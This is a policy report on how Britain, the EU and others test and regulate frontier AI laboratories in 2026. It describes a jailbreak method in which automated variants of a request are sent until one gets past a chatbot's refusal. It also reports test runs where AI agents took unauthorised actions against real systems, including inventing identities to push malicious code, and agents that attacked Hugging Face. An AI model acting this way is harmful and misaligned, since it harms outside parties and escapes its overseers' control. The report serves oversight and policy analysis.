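OpenAI's decisions that spring show that local conditions can deter a laboratory from building data centres without deterring it from hiring. Days after withdrawing from Stargate, a large data centre project in north-east England, it announced that it would more than double its British workforce. Shehadi attributes the withdrawal to high energy costs and to worries about copyright law, after the government said it would not let AI companies use copyrighted works.

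Other American companies arrived at the same time. AI firms leased 565,000 square feet of London offices in the first four months of 2026, more than two and a half times the total for all of 2025, according to *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin reports that the newcomers are driving up pay for people British start-ups also want to hire. The leasing figures indicate how fast the companies are growing, but they do not measure how many engineers the start-ups have lost. The laboratories also train people who later found companies, as David Silver did after leaving DeepMind.

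Anthropic's largest deal with a British company brought little of its computing to Britain. In August it agreed to pay Nscale, a two-year-old London firm, $45 billion over six years for about 460 megawatts of capacity. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*, the data centre is in West Virginia, and its Nvidia chips are due to start running in late 2027. Britain may collect some tax on Nscale's profits, but American officials will have the power to inspect the site. Parliament could in principle impose legal obligations on Nscale as a British company, but it has passed no law on what customers train in Nscale's data centres.

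### How the AI Security Institute gets access

The institute's agreements with companies are voluntary, so it cannot make them submit a model or delay a release until testing is finished. It offers to have skilled testers attack their safeguards before criminals or hostile states can.

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes how such an attack works. A "red team", whose members play the attacker, asks a chatbot for help with something dangerous, such as making a biological weapon. If the chatbot refuses, the team uses a program to send it thousands of altered versions of the request until one succeeds. The team tells the chatbot's developer what worked, and the developer tries to fix it and reports back. The team took about six hours to get hacking advice out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

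Outsiders could do some of this with the public version of a model, but the institute has more access. The AI Security Institute says in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI have given it tools and details of safeguards that the companies do not publish. Knowing how a filter works makes it much easier to find requests that get past it.

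The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, roughly a ninth of the institute's budget. Most of the British staff can earn no more than £145,000, and many turned down far higher pay at AI companies. More laboratories in London therefore make oversight harder, because they compete for the people the institute needs.

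The companies also decide how much the institute learns, because they can legally refuse to answer its questions. According to The New York Times, the institute's researchers do not receive information about how the leading models are trained. The institute says it has "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches. Both accounts could be right if companies explain their safety methods but not their training data or algorithms.

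### Mythos, the June shutdown and the July tests

The arrangement worked well in April, when Anthropic announced its first Mythos model and the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. Six days later, the institute published its findings, which security experts widely cited. It found that the model could exploit poorly defended systems and warned that other developers would probably build models with the same abilities.

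In June the American export order cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, lobbied Washington for several days to restore it for Britain. *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) cites a source who saw "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain, and reports that officials hinted any relaxation would probably apply to every country. The controls later ended for every country.

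An exemption might have achieved little, because Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were British. But the failed request showed that Britain had no say over when the models came back, despite its close alliance with the United States and the hundreds of Anthropic and OpenAI staff in London. It is unclear whether the institute kept its own access during those weeks.

The AI Security Institute certainly had Mythos 5 by late July. Its *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that its researchers ran 122 times on several models, with internet access on and some safety filters off. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by agents using Mythos 5 and two by agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst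 case, an agent invented online identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, and the institute found no resulting harm.

The runs began on 25 July. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. British officials learned something important about two American models without hosting either company's headquarters. They also learned that a testing body can endanger the public if it does not isolate its experiments properly.

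### How Britain lost access to new models in September

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving the institute access. This was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The model had looser safeguards than Anthropic's public models, and only approved American organisations could use it. British officials reportedly feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Yet OpenAI had just let the institute test GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model, before release.

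Anthropic's only public explanation came in the launch announcement, where it wrote that it was working with the American government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible" (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The company did not say that officials had forbidden it to share the model with Britain, but the wording implies that it wanted their agreement first.

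Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, a British official confirmed the report. The United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before allies received the models. A senior official also justified the request more simply, saying "they're American companies".

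British networks face the same attackers as American ones, and delaying the institute's access to models also delays warnings to the people who protect hospitals and banks in Britain. Repairing American networks before sharing a tool that can find their weaknesses makes some sense, but the argument is especially weak for models that anyone can buy. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The companies had launched all three on 22 September, so withholding them from British testers after that date did not keep them from attackers.

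The same American official said the review had been "our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the events of the spring and summer unless the policy was for American agencies to review models before Britain did. OpenAI could have followed such a rule with Astra if the American review ended quickly. There is no public timetable of the reviews to check this against.

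### Whether access has resumed

The White House withdrew its request in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) ran a Reuters summary of the Telegraph's report that companies could again share unreleased models with the institute. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the change on 12 October. He had lobbied Washington for it, and he credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together.

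The interruption ended 17 days after Politico reported it. It lasted longer for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had launched that model 40 days before the reversal. Narayan was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

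Britain therefore has permission to test again, but Narayan did not name an Anthropic model that the institute had examined since September. A published evaluation of such a model, with the date testing began, would settle whether the old arrangement is fully back.

### Offices, skill and American consent

Three things might explain why Britain gets to test these models: the laboratories have offices in London, the institute is good at its work, and the American government allows it. The events of 2026 fit some of these explanations better than others.

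| Event | London offices | The institute's skill | American consent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only Britain, among foreign governments, got Mythos in April | Poor fit, since Anthropic also had offices elsewhere in Europe | Good fit | Unclear, since Washington's part in the choice is not public |
| The institute tested Astra but not Mythos 5.1 | Poor fit, since both companies have London offices | Poor fit, since the testers were the same | Good fit only if American officials had treated the two models differently |
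| Access to new models stopped and returned within weeks | Poor fit, since the offices stayed | Poor fit, since the skills stayed | Good fit |

The loss and return of access in the autumn is the best evidence on consent. The White House's position changed during that period, while Anthropic's London presence was growing and the institute was still able to test models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, had reported in July that American officials were deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

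DeepMind may offer an even better test of the value of location, because its headquarters are in London. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays the Telegraph's report that the reversal restored Britain's access to unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, DeepMind's London headquarters had not protected that access. But the original accounts of the White House request named only Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is unclear whether the request also covered Google.

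American consent does not explain why Britain got better access than other allies. Ten other countries have set up similar institutes, but Britain's is the best funded. Its skill probably made companies willing to share their models, and may have given Narayan something to offer Washington, since American companies and agencies also use the institute's findings. The White House could still veto this access.

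Offices might still help in ways the sequence cannot show. They make it easier to meet people, recruit staff and build the trust that a voluntary agreement depends on. Isolating their effect would require a case where a laboratory opened or closed a British office while the institute and American policy stayed the same.

The July incident may also have influenced Anthropic's decision, although there is no direct evidence that it did. The company might have hesitated to give a stronger hacking model to an institute that had just let its agents reach real systems during tests. The incident does not seem to have deterred AI companies in general, since OpenAI gave the institute Astra only weeks after its own model had misbehaved in the same tests. But it could still have mattered to Anthropic, whose model was responsible for most of the unauthorised actions.

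### The debate about compulsory testing

Narayan defended the voluntary system in August, before Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. He told Reuters that the institute could test almost every frontier model from Western companies before release, and that no country except the United States had comparable access. He said he was interested in protecting the public, not in "obsessing only with the mechanism", and would consider regulation if the voluntary system stopped being good enough. He had similarly told Parliament on 8 July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach.

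This is a reasonable defence of a system that works. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it cannot easily make engineers explain a safeguard's weak points to officials they see as opponents. Companies tell the institute so much partly because it helps them. The institute also had the best record of any foreign testing body.

MPs were less comfortable. On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she also asked what companies have to report after such an incident and whether the government trusted their testing. Later that month a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international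 agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

The Labour MP Alex Sobel, with the campaign group ControlAI, made a narrower and much more drastic proposal. Their Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would ban the development in Britain of AI far more capable than people, and require the government to monitor possible precursors. It is a private member's bill, and such bills seldom become law without the government's support.

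The September dispute strengthens the case for a testing law. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute relies on companies' goodwill, and that only legislation could change this. But the dispute also complicates the case, because a British law would not have solved every problem Britain had in 2026.

If Parliament had required companies to let the institute test frontier models before offering them to British customers, Anthropic could still have withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, because it did not offer that model in Britain. The law might have helped with Opus 5.5. To offer that model to British customers at launch, Anthropic would have had to submit it for testing, and it could have told the White House that British law required this. The White House had only made a request, so a legal duty might have outweighed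 it.

If American officials had instead issued a binding export order, Anthropic would have had to obey its home state and delay the British launch. A testing law would therefore have given Britain bargaining power equal to the value of British sales, and using it would have hurt British customers. Ritchie and colleagues' warning that companies might stop serving Britain applies here, though it is less worrying for a test that companies already accept.

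The bigger gain would be the power to block a dangerous model. At present, if the institute finds that an unreleased model can help someone make a biological weapon, ministers can ask the company to wait and can warn the public. With a suitable law, they could forbid the model's sale in Britain and impose conditions on training or internal use at laboratories in the country. The power to impose those conditions would depend on hosting the laboratory, so they would apply to DeepMind's London researchers and new companies such as Silver's, but not to Anthropic's engineers in San Francisco.

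Parliament would also have to decide what a test covers. eWEEK notes that the same model can be much more dangerous as an agent with passwords, internet access and permission to run programs. Testing only the chatbot would have missed the behaviour the institute found in July, but requiring tests of every combination of tools could leave companies waiting months for approval. One compromise would be to test the model with the tools the company intends to sell, and again when it adds powerful new ones.

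Cavanaugh and Camilleri would make the institute less dependent on early access by expanding its other work. They want it to help British testing firms win business, partly by making Inspect, its free software for evaluating models, an industry standard. They also suggest research into how countries could check each other's compliance with AI agreements. This work is useful and depends less on American consent, but it cannot replace early access, because the purpose of testing an unreleased model is to find dangerous abilities while the company can still fix them.

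### Burnham's Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in the summer, wants international principles before a dedicated British bill, according to Business Quarter. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Burnham plans to use that role to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" with four aims, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

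- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The second and third aims would make monitoring more widespread. The first comes closest to a power to stop, but Burnham has not said who would step in, what law would let them, or whether the compact would be binding. The institute was to publish proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham offered its expertise to other countries.

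Britain has a good reason to start with an international agreement. If the United States agreed to let British experts test American models, the White House could not withdraw that access without breaking its own promise. Britain could not secure that commitment through its own law.

A compact could not take effect before 2027, a long wait when companies now release major models every few weeks. The United States would be the most important signatory, but Trump has argued that developers should largely police themselves. Ministers might even use a weak agreement as an excuse to keep postponing domestic law.

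Britain could pass a modest testing duty now and amend it after the G20 negotiations. A working law might help the negotiators by showing that companies can comply with it. The argument for waiting is stronger for complicated technical standards, because companies would not want to meet several conflicting national versions.

The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require data centres and essential services to follow stricter security rules and report serious attacks within 24 hours. Officials could then learn more about attacks that use AI, but the bill would not require laboratories to submit models for testing. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and pointed to £500 million in the Budget. That money has to cover cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as the testing of frontier models.

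### Has the pursuit of investment delayed a bill?

Britain's efforts to attract AI companies may have contributed to its delay in regulating them, but the evidence is circumstantial. Labour promised binding rules in 2024 and had still not introduced them more than two years later. Officials were drawing up offers for Anthropic while the promised bill remained unintroduced. Sandle describes a government that sees AI as a source of growth, wants Britain to be a leading destination for investment and prefers light regulation. Ministers say that growth and safety go together. In the statement that renamed the AI Safety Institute, preserved by UK Parliament, the government said its economic plans would be impossible unless it could reduce AI's risks.

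Close ties between officials and companies add to the suspicion. Matt Clifford, who wrote Britain's AI plan and advised the prime minister, has taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked Narayan what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching the company. Ian Hogarth handled a similar problem by selling his stake in Anthropic after he joined the institute, when the company was worth a tiny fraction of its present value. Clifford's two roles make it harder for the public to be sure that no one weakened a law to please Anthropic, though neither case shows that anyone did.

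The copyright dispute is evidence on the other side. Ministers refused to let AI companies use copyrighted works, and OpenAI's concerns about the resulting law contributed to the loss of a large data centre. A government that put investment above all else would probably have given in. But artists and publishers had campaigned hard on copyright, and no equally powerful industry is backing a bill on testing unreleased models.

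Ministers had other reasons to wait. The voluntary system had been working until September, Britain changed prime minister in the summer, and a law aimed mainly at American companies could have provoked the White House during a negotiation over access. No published document shows that Anthropic or OpenAI made investment conditional on the absence of a bill. A duty that required only the testing they already accept would add little burden and give them little reason to move their offices elsewhere.

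## European Union: regulating laboratories based elsewhere

The European Union regulates anyone who sells AI in its market, whereas Britain can test new models only while the companies agree and Washington allows it. The EU's AI Act lets officials demand information about a frontier model, examine it, take it off the European market and fine its developer, even if the laboratory has no office in Europe. If this works, a government can oversee a laboratory without competing to host it.

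### How the Act reaches foreign companies

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the Union market. Such models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the rules apply whether or not the provider is in the Union. An American laboratory that sells subscriptions in France therefore has to comply, wherever it keeps its servers. Article 54 requires foreign providers to appoint a representative in the Union so that officials have someone to deal with.

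Under Article 53, providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, which could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, for example because it has a great many users. The provider must then:

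- evaluate the model, including by trying to get round its safeguards;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release and use;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and the machines it runs on against attack and theft.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act, but has to show in some other way that it does.

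Companies that sign the safety chapter give a report on each systemic-risk model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, by the time they release the model. Britain's institute, by contrast, often gets the model itself before release.

### What the AI Office can demand

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed other parts of the Act, but enforcement against general-purpose models began on time. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the postponed dates as December 2027 for high-risk AI systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. General-purpose models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, though this exception matters less every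 month because laboratories replace their models so often.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition or limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 91 | Demand documents and information | It must explain the purpose of the request |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do it | The documents must be insufficient, or officials must be investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require the provider to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Covers the European market only |
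| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings |

The maximum fine for any company with turnover above €500 million is 3% of that turnover. A laboratory with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials evaluating a model ask for its weights, its source code and access to the computers that host it, up to the level the company's own employees have. Officials can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. METR's staff have similar access at Anthropic, but only because Anthropic agreed to it.

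The same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if the danger is urgent and there is initial evidence that the provider broke the Act. This power is weaker than the one the American government used in June, because Anthropic could obey a European ban and go on selling the model everywhere else. The ban would also be easier to follow, because a company can block users by country much more easily than by nationality.

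The AI Office may lack the staff to use these powers well. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 employees, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Its safety team is less than half the size of the technical staff at Britain's institute. The Commission has asked for 38 more people, subject to the 2027 budget. A panel of 60 outside experts advises the office, including Markus Anderljung, who is listed first on the 2023 white paper that raised the problem of regulatory flight (European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*).

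### The first requests for information

*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after the powers began. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described them to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, 2026). The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company.

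By September the Commission was talking publicly about stronger measures. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents.

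In October Euronews reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays that the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. This is the clearest example so far of what the Act adds to a voluntary arrangement, since Britain's institute could only have accepted the first documents or asked again.

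All known enforcement steps have been requests for information, so nobody has yet seen how a laboratory responds to an order that costs it money. The Commission must protect companies' business secrets, which will make it hard for outsiders to judge how much the answers revealed. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

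### Whether Europe could examine Mythos

Anthropic gave its first Mythos model to Britain's institute in April. The AI Office would not say then whether it had access, and Germany's cybersecurity agency had learned about the model only through conversations with the company (The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*). In May the Commission was still asking for access without success (The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*), while OpenAI was sharing its own cybersecurity model with the AI Office. Regnier promised that once the AI Office's powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access" (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

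The first offer had come at the end of May, when Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Project Glasswing, its programme for letting selected organisations use Mythos (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026)). The two sides then had to agree on secure access. On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and had previously received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to its first partners three months earlier.

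It is unclear how much the AI Act contributed to this result. Access came 39 days after the new powers began, but Anthropic had made its offer two months before they did, and Regnier attributed the result to "constructive engagement". The prospect of a legal order may still have encouraged the company to settle. The American export controls in June may explain some of the delay.

ENISA's access is also different from oversight by the AI Office. ENISA can use what it learns to help defend European networks, but only the Commission can restrict a general-purpose model under the Act. The September announcement named ENISA as the tester and did not mention an AI Office evaluation. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* points out that neither side explained which configuration ENISA had received or what would happen if it found a serious problem.

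The AI Office might have struggled to compel access to the first Mythos model even if its powers had begun earlier. The Act covers models on the Union market, and Anthropic had given this one mainly to American companies. In April Regnier relied instead on the code of practice, which Anthropic had signed. He said the code obliges companies to assess risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe" (Mobile World Live's *Anthropic talks AI models with European Commission* (2026)). That duty does not clearly entitle officials to test the model themselves.

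The Commission had a stronger argument for Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5. If Anthropic sold Fable 5 in Europe, officials could say that the shared model was already on the market.

### Work inside a laboratory before release

The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic raises a harder legal problem, because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin think the AI Office therefore has no authority over the summer's incidents, which happened during tests. Virkkunen disagrees and maintains that the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents (The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026)).

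Each side can cite the text in its favour. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and an agent that breaks into another company's computers is acting in the real world. But that phrase seems to refer to deliberate trials, and the laboratories thought they were running simulations. The Commission can also cite Article 55, which requires providers to reduce systemic risks that come from a model's development as well as its use. Its case is strongest for a model that the company was already selling in Europe when the test went wrong, because the exemption covers only work before release.

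A laboratory could also keep its most dangerous model for internal use only. The Act was written mainly for products, so it would be difficult to apply to a model in San Francisco that no European can buy. European officials, unlike Californian ones, would have to argue that the company's other models gave them authority over its internal work.

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, call this conduct "avoision", meaning that it complies with the letter of a law but defeats its purpose and saves the company money. The relevant versions they describe are keeping a model off the European market and using the research exemption. They compare the second to Japan's killing of about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. They found little documented avoision of the AI Act, since it was still new when they wrote.

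The usual reply to such concerns is that Europe is too large a market to give up. That gives the EU fairly good leverage over internal models too, because a laboratory that wants to sell any frontier model to the EU's roughly 450 million people has to deal with the AI Office, which can ask about security and testing throughout the company. The leverage is weak if the company thinks an honest answer would harm it more than losing its European sales.

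### Delaying a model or keeping it out of Europe

A company can escape European rules without moving, by not selling in Europe. In the earlier model of regulatory competition, the cost of moving (m) then matters less than the company's profit from European customers. As long as that profit exceeds the cost of complying, the company will keep selling in Europe.

The comparison changes if a rule slows down the company's work everywhere. Suppose a European safety test would take a month, and postponing the launch would cost the company 300 if done worldwide but 60 if done only in Europe. The company will launch elsewhere first. It still takes the test before launching in Europe, so the rule protects Europeans from a model that fails, but not from an attack that someone outside Europe carries out with the same model during that month.

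Companies have often threatened to withhold products, and have sometimes done so. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. Google left out the EU when it launched its chatbot Bard in 180 countries that May, then released it there in July after discussions with the Irish privacy regulator.

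Italy provides the best evidence that a market can get a foreign laboratory to make changes, because it did so alone. Its privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The company restored the service four weeks later, after adding an age check and a way for users to object to the use of their data for training. But these changes were easy to make, and an order to redesign a model might have kept ChatGPT out for much longer.

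Meta is the main counterexample. In July 2024 it decided to withhold from the EU its new Llama models that handle both images and text, blaming unpredictable regulation. Its licence for Llama 4 the following April still barred European companies and residents from using such models. Meta earns its money from advertising and gives Llama away, so it lost less by withholding the models than OpenAI would lose by withholding ChatGPT.

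Most of these disputes concerned privacy law, so they are imperfect evidence about safety rules. They suggest that companies accept moderate costs to sell in Europe and that delays of a few months are common. None involved the Commission demanding something as expensive as the withdrawal of a leading model.

### Objections from Washington

Nearly all the companies the AI Office watches most closely are American, and President Trump treats European action against them as an attack on the United States. In February 2025 he signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes and rules on American technology companies. In July 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a competition law, he accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares.

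The size of the European market is less help against tariff threats. A laboratory that refuses to comply gives up its own sales, but a tariff hurts European carmakers and farmers who have nothing to do with AI. The Commission may therefore hesitate to fine a laboratory even when the laboratory would rather pay than leave. However, European retaliation would hurt American exporters, and the Commission announced the Google fine despite the threats.

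American export controls could cause a more direct conflict. If the AI Office demanded a model's weights, the Commerce Department could require a licence to hand them to foreign officials. Anthropic or OpenAI would then have to disobey one of the two governments. The company would probably obey Washington, because it could expect criminal penalties for violating export controls, and a fine or the loss of the European market for refusing the AI Office. The Commission could respond by keeping the model off the market, which would protect Europeans from the product, but officials would learn nothing about it.

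### Mistral and the rules for foundation models

Mistral is Europe's one well-known developer of large models, and its influence on the AI Act shows how a company can shape regulation when its government wants to protect it. The company started in Paris in April 2023 and raised €105 million within two months, in a round led by the American investor Lightspeed.

That June the European Parliament proposed binding duties for the developers of all foundation models, the term then in use for large general-purpose models. Negotiators later moved towards a tiered system with heavier duties for the most powerful ones. In November, France, Germany and Italy rejected this and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation models in a joint paper. Developers would publish information about their models and follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. The three governments wanted the law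 to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

Mistral wanted much the same thing. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that month that the Act should return to its original purpose of making products safe. Cédric O, President Macron's digital minister until 2022, was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder. He had warned that the Act could kill the company.

These facts show that Mistral tried to influence the law and had good access to the French government, but they do not prove that it changed the government's mind. Macron already wanted European AI companies and disliked rules that might hold them back. Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha, to consider, and Italy had no company of comparable importance. Mistral's arguments probably strengthened France's position, but France might have taken the same position without them.

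The three governments got only part of what they wanted. The agreement of 8 December 2023 kept binding duties and fines for general-purpose models. It reserved the safety duties for models with systemic risk, and the threshold of 10²⁵ operations was high enough that probably only a few American models exceeded it at the time. Developers that publish their weights, as Mistral then did, were also exempt from some documentation rules. Macron still complained that Europe would regulate things it would no longer invent.

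On 26 February 2024, eleven weeks after the agreement, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and an investment of €15 million. Mistral released its most powerful model the same day, without publishing the weights, and Microsoft began selling it through its cloud service. Some members of the European Parliament felt cheated. The Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak, who had helped negotiate the Act, said the argument about European champions seemed to have been a front for American technology companies.

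The evidence for that accusation is mostly the timing. Mistral may well have been talking to Microsoft while it was lobbying, since such deals take time, but no public document shows that Microsoft directed its arguments. The €15 million investment was also small. It would have bought less than 1% of Mistral at the company's December valuation of about €2 billion, and American investors already owned a good deal more. Britain's competition authority concluded in May that the deal had not given Microsoft enough influence over Mistral to qualify for a merger investigation. In September 2025, the Dutch chip-equipment company ASML invested €1.3 billion, which gave Mistral a large European shareholder.

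The episode supports the critics' concern that a government will weaken rules to protect its own laboratory. France argued for softer rules on every foundation model, including those of OpenAI and Google, because it hoped a French company would catch up with them. The promise of a national champion was enough to persuade the government, without any company having to threaten to leave.

European companies continued to press for delay. In July 2025 Mensch joined other chief executives in asking the Commission to suspend the Act's main duties for two years. France and Germany later asked for the rules on high-risk uses to be postponed, and the AI Omnibus postponed them. The rules for frontier models survived, perhaps because they apply mainly to American companies, which have no European government to defend them. If so, having few laboratories at home has made it easier for Europe to keep strict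 rules on frontier models.

### France's offers to AI companies

France has nevertheless tried harder than most European countries to attract AI companies. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Macron announced €109 billion of planned investment in French AI, mostly from private and foreign investors. The largest commitments were:

| Investor | Sum announced | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United Arab Emirates | €30 billion to €50 billion | A data centre campus of up to 1 GW |
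| Brookfield (Canada) | €20 billion | Data centres and related infrastructure |
| Fluidstack (Britain) | €10 billion | A 1 GW supercomputer |

In return, France offered nuclear electricity, faster grid connections and 35 data-centre sites the government had already chosen. Bpifrance, the public investment bank, planned to invest up to €10 billion in AI by 2029. Macron also promised simpler rules and said Europe had to "resynchronise" with the rest of the world.

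Much less money has been spent than promised. Thirteen months after the announcement, Fluidstack still had only its memorandum of understanding. Plans for the Emirati money are more definite. It is meant for a 1.4 GW campus near Paris that the Emirati fund MGX is developing with Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia. The partners estimated the first phase at €8.5 billion and expected to start building in the second half of 2026 and to open in 2028. On that timetable, little of the €109 billion could have produced working computing capacity by the end of 2026.

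If the campus opens, France will gain leverage as the host state over any laboratory that rents computers there, including American ones. But France offered the investors land, electricity and the promise of simpler rules, and a government that has spent years attracting a data centre may be reluctant to switch it off.

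## The Emirates and India: hosting data centres

The United Arab Emirates, which promised France money for a data centre near Paris, is building a much larger campus at home. It offered American AI companies money, land and electricity to come to Abu Dhabi, and India is using tax relief to attract them. Washington could stop a whole frontier laboratory from leaving, so both countries are getting data centres instead, where American companies can run models they developed in the United States. The two cases therefore test how much a government gains from hosting compute alone.

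### Stargate UAE and the Abu Dhabi campus

The American and Emirati presidents unveiled the project in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described a planned campus of 5 GW, starting with a 1 GW data centre, and called it the largest such project outside the United States. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42.

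The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, costs $30 billion. G42 is building it for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, and Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank are also partners. The first 200 megawatts, 4% of the planned campus, were due to start working in 2026. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December that the two buildings for this capacity were complete. A finished building still needs working chips, power and cooling before it can run a model.

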